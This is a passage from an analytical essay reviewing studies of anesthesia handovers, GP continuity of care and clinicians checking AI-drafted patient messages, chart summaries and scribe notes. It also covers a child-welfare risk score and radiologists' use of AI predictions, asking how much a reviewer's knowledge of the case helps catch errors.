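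The trial conflicts with the 44% figure, but hardly at all with the larger American cohorts. Two of these, with 135,810 and 121,077 patients, found odds 8% and 9% higher after a handover, and both results fall inside the trial's confidence interval. All three studies are therefore consistent with the possibility that handovers do a little harm. Confounding probably explains much of the higher estimates. Random assignment deals with this because operations that go badly should then turn up about equally often in both groups.

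The trial's circumstances may also have made its handovers safer than many others. It excluded nights and weekends. According to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by Meersch, each German operating room has its own anesthesiologist, and a supervisor is responsible for three or four rooms. A change of anesthesiologist in the room could therefore leave someone in charge who already knew the patient, whereas Ontario's cases were complete handovers from one anesthesiologist to another. Meersch told a congress of ESAIC, the European anesthesiology society, that the supervisors also knew which patients were in the trial, although the anesthesiologists in the room did not. None of the hospitals had a standardized handover protocol, but the investigators told staff what information to pass on.

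A handover can lose information even when its measured effect is near zero. APSF's *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* points out that the replacement may be less tired and may notice a hazard that the first anesthesiologist missed. Those benefits could cancel out the harm from whatever the handover left out. HandiCAP measured the net effect of changing the person, which is what a hospital needs to know to plan its shifts, but it can't isolate the effect of losing the first anesthesiologist's knowledge.

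Evidence on the quality of handovers bears more directly on that value. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety* (2023) describes a study of more than 120,000 operations at one American medical center, 40.4% of which included a handover. In 2019 the center began encouraging staff to use a structured tool in the electronic record that shows preoperative notes, medications, blood loss and the main events so far. It also has a place for the provider's concerns and plans, which an ordinary chart may lack. Use of the tool rose from about 30% to 90%, and the extra harm after handovers fell over the same period.

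This study also made a comparison over time, so it has the same weakness as the study in nine hospitals, and its later years included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Scott Segal, the study's corresponding author, said a randomized trial was still needed. But in both studies, harm fell when staff passed on more of what they knew, while patients kept changing hands as before.

### Years with the same doctor

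*Continuity of care*, in which the same clinician sees the same patient over time, avoids most handoffs. Norway is a good place to study it because nearly everyone there has a named general practitioner (GP), recorded in national registers. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths in 2018 among 4,552,978 people according to how long they had been with their GP.

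| Years with the same GP | Mean age of patients | Odds ratio for death before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| 2–3 | 37 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | 38 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| 6–10 | 40 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| 11–15 | 39 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| More than 15 | 56 | 4.03 | 0.75 |

After adjustment, people who had been with their GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying than people in their first year with theirs. Their odds of emergency hospital admission were 28% lower, and their odds of using out-of-hours services were 30% lower.

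Before adjustment the result is reversed, and patients with the longest relationships had four times the odds of dying, mainly because they were much older. The finding therefore depends on how well Sandvik and colleagues adjusted for age, illness, education and other differences between the groups. They describe their illness score, which is based on 14 groups of diagnoses, as far from perfect. Because the adjustment is so large, even a small error in it could affect the result.

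Sandvik and colleagues argue that the association must be causal because it grows steadily with the length of the relationship. But anything that helps people both stay with one doctor and live longer, such as a settled home life, could produce the same gradient. They also cite a survey of 8,068 older Americans that found no such gradient after adjustment, though it was far smaller than their own study.

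Engström, André and colleagues (2025), in *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, reviewed 18 observational studies from several countries and concluded that higher continuity probably reduces premature mortality by 10% to 15%. They rated the certainty of this as moderate, the second-highest of four levels on GRADE, a standard scale for medical evidence. They took off one level for the risk of confounding. They also accept that nobody can claim cause and effect from such studies, which is hard to reconcile with the word "improves" in their title.

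The evidence on mortality is also limited in variety. Only four of the review's 18 studies looked at deaths, and two Norwegian ones supply 94% of the participants. One is by Sandvik and colleagues. The other also counts deaths in 2018, among Norwegians aged 60 to 90, so many of the same people must appear in both.

*Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality* (Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad, 2021) mainly argues that the usual way of measuring continuity overstates its benefit. The usual measure is the share of a patient's visits that are with their own GP, so six visits out of ten gives a score of 0.6. People who suddenly become ill often see whichever doctor is free, which lowers their score, and the same illness makes them more likely to go into hospital or die. Low continuity can therefore look dangerous when it is partly a sign of being ill.

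To get around this, Hetlevik and colleagues gave each patient a score based on the visits of the other patients on the same GP's list. Suppose a GP has three patients. Anna saw the GP on 8 of her 10 visits, Bjørn on 3 of 7 and Clara on 12 of 12. Anna's score is 15 out of 19, from Bjørn's and Clara's visits combined, so a sudden illness of her own can't lower it. If continuity protects patients, those whose GP offers more of it should still do better on average.

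Across 757,873 patients, the results for a rise of 0.2 in each index were as follows.

| Outcome | Patient's own visits | Other patients' visits |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions of all kinds | 5.8% lower | 1.6% lower |
| Emergency admissions for conditions that good primary care can often manage | 8.1% lower | 1.9% lower |
| Deaths | 8.3% lower | No association |

The new index could instead understate the benefit, because GPs who offer more continuity may attract more patients with chronic illnesses, as Hetlevik and colleagues acknowledge. But unless this bias is large, the estimate for deaths is precise enough to rule out anything close to an 8% reduction. Engström and colleagues nevertheless used the 8.3% figure in their review instead of the result that Hetlevik and colleagues preferred. On this evidence, continuity probably prevents some hospital admissions, but its effect on deaths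 is much less certain than a rating of "moderate" implies.

### Why a familiar doctor might help

If continuity does help patients, accumulated case knowledge may be one reason. Sandvik and colleagues cite a survey of 133 Norwegian GPs in which building up extensive knowledge of a patient took at least a year and often five. Engström and colleagues note that a GP who has seen a patient many times can also compare how the patient looks today with how they usually look. That comparison is hard to make from a chart.

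Trust could produce the same figures even if the GP knew nothing special about the patient. People who trust their doctor are more likely to take the drugs they are prescribed, and may mention a symptom sooner. A doctor may also feel more responsible for a patient she expects to see again, and so follow up a test result that a stranger would leave to someone else. But formally assigning responsibility does not seem to be enough. In 2014, 139 English practices gave patients aged 75 and over a named GP. According to Sandvik and colleagues, two years later those patients were no more likely to see the same doctor and no less likely to need an emergency admission.

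The remaining explanation is that healthier or more settled people keep their doctors for longer. Studying breaks in continuity that patients did not choose would help test this. Sandvik and colleagues mention a Norwegian study in which even short breaks led to more out-of-hours visits and more avoidable admissions, which is some evidence against a pure selection effect. We can't tell from the study whether this happened because patients lost a doctor who knew them or because they couldn't get an appointment.

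Two results suggest that good records can replace much of what a familiar doctor provides. Hetlevik and colleagues found that patients did about as well when other GPs, seen during normal hours, handled more of the visits from their GP's list. These GPs were nearly always colleagues in the same practice who shared the same records. Emergency admissions were clearly higher when more of the visits were to out-of-hours services, where doctors could not see the GP's records. However, colleagues in a small practice may also know each other's patients, and heavy out-of-hours use may be a sign that appointments are hard to get.

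Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, compared 61,129 patients who had changed their named GP within four years with 121,118 who had not. All had asthma, diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In both groups, patients who saw their named GP for a smaller share of their visits were generally more likely to die, although the study used the index that Hetlevik and colleagues criticized. Changing GP made no significant difference to mortality. Pahlavanyali and colleagues suggest that records and well-organized care made up for the loss of the old doctor, since records in Norway usually move with the patient.

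This is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to work from records, but averages over thousands of patients reveal little about rare errors in those records. If the woman with the blood-pressure tablet changed her GP, her chart would move with her and would still list the tablet. A few patients like her would not visibly change a national death rate, even if their old GPs would have caught the mistake every time.

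### From treating patients to approving drafts

All the clinicians in these studies act on their cases. An anesthesiologist who takes over an operation watches the monitors, gives drugs and changes course if something looks wrong. A GP questions and examines the patient, then decides what to do next. A person who reviews AI output usually approves or rejects a finished proposal. Catching someone else's mistake is only a small part of what a familiar GP does, so even if continuity caused the entire 25% reduction in the odds of death, we could infer little from it about how many more errors a familiar reviewer would catch.

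This difference could make case knowledge either more or less important in review. The replacement anesthesiologist can recover some of what the handover left out by observing the patient, and in HandiCAP there were typically about two hours of anesthesia left. A reviewer who sees only a draft cannot do this, which would make missing knowledge more harmful. But the reviewer has less to add if the AI system has already read a good chart.

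The studies also use rough stand-ins for knowledge. The Norwegian registers record how long a patient has been on a GP's list, and Ontario's billing codes record that a replacement finished the case, but neither records what the doctors knew. A GP who has had a patient for 15 years may have forgotten the detail that matters. The study of handoffs in nine hospitals comes closest to a reviewer's situation, because it recorded both what doctors passed on and how many errors followed. But it counted errors in the patients' care as a whole, and did not measure how often a well-informed doctor stopped a mistake someone else had proposed.

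## What clinicians catch when they review AI drafts

Studies of AI drafts come closer than studies of handoffs to measuring how often a well-informed clinician stops a bad proposal. In these studies, clinicians read AI-written text and decide whether to change it. Their knowledge of the patient varies widely. Some have never met the patient, some have only a file, and others are answering their own patients or have just finished the visit that the AI is writing up.

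### Patients the reviewer has never met

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average and that only one of the 20 fixed all four.

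The four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, so one unusually difficult draft can't explain this result. The 20 physicians had 80 chances to catch an error across the four faulty drafts and missed two thirds of them, or about 53. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each draft, which accounts for 52 of those misses. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, although nearly all of them had let at least one error through.

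PcMED Project is good evidence that qualified people approve many faulty drafts, but it doesn't show how many of those drafts a doctor who knew the patient would have stopped. It does not report what record the physicians could open or which errors a record would have exposed, so we can't tell whether any trained physician could have spotted the errors or only one who knew the patient's history. The study also had no comparison group of physicians who knew the patients.

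PcMED Project also doesn't give the number of needless changes to the other 14 drafts. Without that number, we can't tell whether the physician who fixed all four errors was unusually perceptive or just rewrote everything.

### Working from the file

A physician checking an AI chart summary can compare it with the original notes. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health on 147 AI summaries. The physicians pointed out missing information 46 times and false information five times. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in a note it covered. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate" where the cardiology note had "severe".

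Some of the omissions came from the input limit of the older model behind the tool. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 could process only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so one physician got a summary of just two notes. Current models can process far more. But this limit doesn't explain the missing transplant, because the tool had been given that note.

Kahl and colleagues remark that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. Their method could not measure this, because they counted only what the physicians noticed. If they are right, the true ratio of omissions to inventions is higher than the nine to one in the physicians' comments. To find every omission, a physician would have to read all the notes that the summary was meant to replace.

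In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or individual advice. It then writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, can edit them, and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

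Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and 20 experienced primary care physicians were the overseers. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also interviewed the actors under the same rules. The overseers did not know whose work they were reviewing. Other physicians then rated both the original and edited notes.

The overseers accepted g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, though, they saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan. They often added tests or advice to seek more urgent care, and they cut long passages such as the justification for the diagnosis. They also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, which they could do because the transcript let them look up what the patient had typed.

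But the edits improved the diagnosis in only four scenarios, made it worse in 13 and did not change its quality in 43. In the management plans, the choice of tests generally got worse and the follow-up advice got better, but the plans showed no statistically significant improvement overall.

These overseers were in much the same position as the doctor who checks the blood-pressure draft against the chart. Everything they knew about the patient came from an interview that g-AMIE had conducted and already used. They could catch a false statement about the interview, but not a fact that the interview had failed to bring out. Such facts must have existed, because g-AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for the scenarios. (The human interviewers covered even fewer, and a good clinician would not ask about every one.)

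An overseer could add only her own judgment to the diagnosis, and g-AMIE was already good at diagnosis. Its leading diagnosis was right in about 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The overseers' edits helped more often when a person, rather than g-AMIE, had done the interview, improving the diagnosis in 12 scenarios for the physicians and 10 for the other group. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, because a weak note has more room to improve. The result also fits Campagner and colleagues' finding that clinicians add little to an AI that is more accurate than they are.

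Some of the apparent harm may be disagreement between physicians. The raters thought the overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE's cases, but the overseers had received no special training and may have had a different clinic in mind. In interviews, overseers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly, which would have given them information that g-AMIE didn't have and might have changed their edits.

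### The clinician's own patients

Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations on a patient portal that uses AI to draft doctors' replies. The clinicians in the study did not review any drafts, so it does not test how clinicians correct drafts to their own patients.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 exchanges in which a patient wrote to a primary care clinic and a clinician replied. They trained AI models on 144,000 of these and evaluated the models' draft replies to 700 messages. Another model estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into a human-written reply.

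Only 300 of those 700 replies came from the clinicians who had dealt with the patients at the time. For the other 400, the researchers asked nurses and other primary care clinicians to write an ideal reply from the message and a summary of the chart. The study therefore mostly compares AI models with people who worked from the same file.

That file was thin. It gave the patient's age range and gender, active problems, up to ten recent encounters and current medications.

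When a patient's file contains little information, one option is to ask the patient, and the models differed sharply from the clinicians in how often they did so. The table shows how often replies contained each kind of content. "Adapted models" are those that Seegmiller and colleagues trained with their own method, which rewards the kinds of content clinicians want.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Adapted models |
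|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The measured gap in questions is probably somewhat inflated, because the form for the ideal replies had a separate box for each kind of content, which would encourage clinicians to include questions. Still, the unadapted models' replies nearly always explained what was wrong or what to do, and hardly ever included questions. Training closed most of this gap without giving the models any new facts about the patients.

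In an example from the press release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Any doctor could have thought of that question without having met her, but only she could answer it. The physician used domain expertise to recognize which case knowledge to get.

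Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would save clinicians about a quarter of their editing. Clinicians would have to edit each other's drafts about as much, so the other three quarters should not be counted as errors. When three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, using one clinician's answer as a draft for another would have saved only 24%. Their answers differed this much even though none of them could have known the patient, because the messages were partly synthetic.

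Studies in working clinics better show what clinicians do with drafts to real patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, some of which tested drafts in live inboxes. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in a study by English and colleagues, 20% in one by Garcia and colleagues, and 17.5% in one by Afshar and colleagues, where they used only 2.6% with little or no editing.

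These figures are more reassuring than the results of the simulation by Biro and colleagues, because a clinician who ignores a draft can't approve its errors. But the figures don't show that clinicians recognized mistakes. Clinicians in the study by Garcia and colleagues complained of inaccurate drafts, but also of irrelevant content and the wrong tone. Some of the people answering were nurses or medical assistants, who may not have known the patient either.

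Missing context was at least part of the problem. English and colleagues found that some drafts became useful once the AI also received the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit. The patient's own doctor might remember this information, and any colleague could look it up.

### Doctors who were in the room

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor who reviews the draft has a great deal of independent information because she took part in the conversation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They also filled in a short form for 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit.

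Clinicians reported that 18% of these AI scribe drafts left out something they would have included. Made-up information appeared in 11.5%, and 9.3% misattributed a real remark or included one by mistake. About one draft in 20 contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

Some of these errors would have been very hard to spot for anyone who had not been at the visit, even another doctor, because the drafts could have looked like ordinary clinic notes. One draft confused a drug the patient had stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before. Another wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. A third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

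This supports the weak claim that knowing the case makes reviewers more likely to catch a definable class of errors. But Taylor and colleagues counted only the errors that physicians reported, and nobody compared the notes with recordings to find the errors they missed. The physicians also answered a question about each type of error in turn, while a doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic gets no such prompts.

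Data from the scribe's vendor give some idea of normal practice. Physicians left 15% of 960 notes unedited and changed 9% of the words in the typical note. Such light editing was not necessarily careless, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Differences in the scribe's accuracy could hardly explain such a wide range, so much of it must come from the physicians' own habits.

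In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) used a better method for finding omissions. They gave recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the resulting notes with a carefully checked transcript. Omissions made up 84% of the errors, about five times as many as inaccurate and invented statements combined. The UC Davis physicians had reported a much more even mix, with omissions in 64 notes, inventions in 41 and misplaced remarks in 33.

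One possible explanation is that even a doctor who was in the room overlooks much of what a note leaves out, because nothing in the note reminds her of it. Or she may have noticed the gaps and not minded. Draper and colleagues counted any missing clinical detail, whereas the UC Davis form covered only information that the physician would have put in the note herself.

Doctors who rated the errors for Draper and colleagues considered only 5% of the omissions serious, compared with 18% to 19% of the false statements. A doctor might therefore reasonably ignore most omissions, but there were so many that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors.

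### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

Human review appears much more effective for notes made with speech recognition. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. They cite this figure in a passage about clinicians who edit and approve AI drafts, so a reader could easily mistake it for a result about AI scribes.

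*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. The software turned the dictation into text but did not summarize it. A professional transcriptionist then corrected each note, and the physician who had dictated it checked and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcript from each recording to find the errors at each stage.

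| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who reduced significant errors by 91%. They would not normally have met the patient, but they can usually listen to the recording, which is independent of the software's mistakes. The physicians knew the patients and had spoken the words themselves, and they removed about half of the remaining errors. The two groups can't be compared directly, because the easiest errors were gone by the time the physicians saw the notes, and the typical note then waited almost a day for a signature. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer with a good independent record can do very well without knowing the patient.

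Some errors got past every reviewer. One physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to be taken every four hours "PRN" (as needed). The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The signed note looked like a normal prescription, but it instructed the patient to take the opioid every four hours whether or not it was needed.

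Reviewing an AI scribe's note is harder than reviewing a dictated one. A dictated note should normally include every word the physician spoke, so any difference between the recording and the text is probably a mistake. An AI scribe is supposed to omit most of the conversation, so the reviewer has to judge whether it omitted the right things. The 7.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many errors remain in AI-drafted notes after a doctor signs them.

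### Why these results cannot be ranked

Physicians in the simulation caught a third of the faulty drafts, and physicians who checked their own dictation caught half of the remaining errors. Familiarity may explain the difference, but the studies measured different things, so comparing their results can't establish that.

| Study | What the clinicians did | Standard for errors | What the study measured |
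|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Edited replies to patients | Errors the researchers knew about | Faulty drafts missed |
| Vedadi and colleagues | Edited diagnoses and plans | Physicians' ratings against a scripted case | Quality before and after editing |
| Seegmiller and colleagues | Wrote their own replies | One clinician's reply | Estimated editing |
| Taylor and colleagues | Assessed notes on their own visits | The same physician's judgment | Errors reported |
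| Zhou and colleagues | Signed notes they had dictated | A transcript of the recording | Errors remaining |

Only Biro and Zhou and their colleagues could calculate how many errors reviewers missed, and a bad reply to a patient is a very different kind of error from a misheard word. The clinicians also worked under different pressures. Unlike a physician in a simulation, one signing real notes may have several patients waiting. She is also responsible for what happens to them, and might therefore take more care even if she remembered nothing about the case. The AI systems also differed, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

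Random assignment would remove most of these differences, but none of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to familiar or unfamiliar patients. The review by Hu and colleagues includes one randomized trial, in which Tai-Seale and colleagues varied when physicians got access to AI drafts. With the drafts, physicians spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies, and their reply time did not change.

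A group practice could test the effect of a doctor's familiarity with the patient. When a patient wrote in, a computer would randomly send the AI's draft to the patient's long-standing doctor or to a colleague with similar training. Both would have the same chart and amount of time. Patients who had kept their doctor for many years would then be about equally common in the two groups, which would avoid the main weakness of the Norwegian studies of continuity. Each doctor would review drafts for both her own and her colleagues' patients, so an unusually strict doctor would affect both groups alike.

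The faulty drafts should include impossible doses, contradictions of the chart, and errors that the chart can't reveal. The last kind is the hardest to prepare because the researchers would first have to find out facts missing from the chart, perhaps by calling patients and asking what they actually take.

If case knowledge matters in the way the weak claim predicts, doctors who know the patient should do better mainly on errors that can't be detected from the chart. If they also do much better at catching the impossible doses, they are probably just taking more care with their own patients.

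When researchers test whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts, most of the drafts should be correct, so that the researchers can count false alarms and the doctors don't come to expect an error every few messages. Biro and colleagues put errors in four of 18 drafts. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, about 7% of AI drafts to cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death.

If colleagues caught a third of the faulty drafts, as the physicians in the simulation did, and doctors who knew the patient caught half, the trial would need about 130 faulty drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably need more because each doctor would review several drafts. Someone would also have to intercept every faulty reply before it reached a patient.

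A useful addition would be a group of colleagues who must phone the patient before approving a draft. If they caught as many errors as the patients' long-standing doctors, a phone call could give a practice much of the benefit of familiarity.

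## Whether reviewers use what they know

A reviewer can know a fact that would expose an error and still approve the draft, because the fact doesn't come to mind or she trusts the AI more than her own memory. The example of the thousand drafts assumed that reviewers who have the relevant facts use them 80% of the time. Several studies have tested what people do with their own information when a machine also gives them an answer.

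### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

When someone calls the hotline for suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker looks up the family in the county's records and decides whether someone should investigate. The records can run to hundreds of items, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical model that condenses them into a score from 1 to 20. A high score means a child is likely to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another call. When the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

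For a time, a fault in the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs. Database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high, though usually not by much. They could still use what the caller had told them and open the correct records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did in 11,802 cases.

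Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. If they had followed the score alone, the two rates would have been the same. They also investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake.

The workers took some account of the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labeled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45%.

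De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the call and the records was a key reason for these results. The tool used the same records, but the error arose after the data left them, so workers could find it by checking the records. They also knew how to read the records, because they had made these decisions for years without a score. The tool displayed only a number. If it had also listed its inputs, workers might have spotted the error, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

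The study is retrospective, so it can't separate these explanations. Every worker had the call, the records and the earlier training, so there was no comparison group without them. People hired after the tool arrived may never learn to judge a family's records without a score, and they might do worse.

The results also don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. A worker who made up her own mind from the records and gave the score a little weight would produce the same pattern. This is fairly good news for oversight, because a reviewer with good information of her own can limit the harm from an error without detecting it.

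The workers' choices were judged against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. There is some other evidence that they chose well. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. But the social workers who decided whether to provide services may have relied on the same records, and nobody knows what they would have found in the cases that the hotline closed.

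Workers were much better at making up for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to whether they investigated. One possible reason is that leaving a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Another is that when a query wrongly returned zero, it left out something specific that a worker could find, such as an earlier welfare case, while there may be nothing comparable to find when a score is too high.

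Among the cases that should have been mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This result looks a little too good, because workers had investigated only 58% of such cases before the tool existed, and a misleadingly low score should not have made them more vigilant. Errors that large were rare, so the estimate is probably rough.

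### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Unlike the fault in Allegheny County, an experiment can vary what people know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, by random assignment, also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the AI had used only the X-ray.

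A patient's history matters because different conditions can look alike on an X-ray. A cloudy patch in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely. Without a cough, blood is more likely, and cancer is a greater concern.

Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared each estimate with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Clinical history brought the estimates 4.0% closer to this standard. Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to those predictions, but did not significantly improve the estimates on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The benefit of history did not differ significantly between radiologists with and without the AI's predictions.

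The 4.0% improvement is small. The average estimate was 0.22 away from the standard on a scale from 0 to 1, so history reduced the error by less than 0.01. Even this could be partly an artifact, because the five experts had read the history too. If a referring doctor's note wrongly suggested pneumonia, it could mislead both the radiologist and the experts, and their shared mistake would count as an improvement.

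However, most of the evidence in this task was in the X-ray, which everyone could see. When a patient asks about a tablet that her doctor stopped by phone, the material the AI used contains none of the decisive evidence. Case knowledge could therefore be far more valuable there than in this experiment.

The AI's average effect was about zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Its predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it gave intermediate probabilities. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent. An ideal reasoner who understood the AI would not do worse on average after seeing its predictions, so the radiologists must have combined them wrongly with their own readings.

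### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule to the radiologists' estimates:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own (d = 1), and works out the likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own.

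Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely. The AI then makes a prediction, based on signs she missed, that is ten times as common for patients with the condition as for those without it. Her estimate should rise to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's prediction, the factor of ten shrinks to about 1.8, and her estimate rises to only 65%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

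The other mistake was a form of correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and for one patient the radiologist puts the probability at 60% and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI usually gives a higher figure when she finds an X-ray this suspicious, so its prediction should make her less sure. If, among patients she rates at 60%, an AI prediction of 30% is half as common for those who have the condition as for those who don't, she should lower her estimate to 43%. If she instead treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she counts its prediction as evidence for the condition, because 30% is well above 10%. She then raises her estimate to 85% at full weight, or to 67% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

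In this example, underweighting the AI helps her because it limits how far she moves in the wrong direction. Persuading her to trust the AI more would make her estimate worse unless she also learned to allow for the overlap.

The radiologists behaved this way. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who ignored the overlap.

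| How the AI's evidence appears | Share of readings | Effect of the AI on distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than it really is | 25.1% | 0.095 closer |
| Stronger than it really is | 52.4% | 0.032 further away |
| Pointing the wrong way | 22.5% | 0.042 further away |

The large gains in a quarter of the readings roughly cancel the smaller losses in the rest.

The formula may not describe how people think. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI then recommended "over 21" or "under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. They barely changed them when the AI confirmed a confident belief and changed them most when it contradicted one. A formula like the one Agarwal and colleagues used predicts the smallest changes when people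 are nearly certain, and it fitted these data less well than two alternatives. This result may not apply to radiologists, because guessing ages is very different from reading X-rays and the AI in this experiment gave no probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists worse also comes directly from their experiment, so it does not depend on the formula.

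Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would usually be better to leave a case entirely to the AI or entirely to a radiologist than to have a radiologist read it with AI help. Their co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol also called for separate roles in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But cases that go to the AI alone get no reviewer, so nobody can apply a history that the AI never saw. The calculation also relies on an academic AI model from 2019 and on radiologists who made these two mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may not apply to generative AI.

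### When context helps and when it doesn't

Giving people a patient's history does not ensure that they use it. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries reasoning aloud about chest X-rays. Most of the images came with clinical context, such as the reason for the examination or the patient's earlier illnesses, but the readers mentioned it in only 54.9% of the readings where it was available. Trainees and senior radiologists mentioned it at about the same rate.

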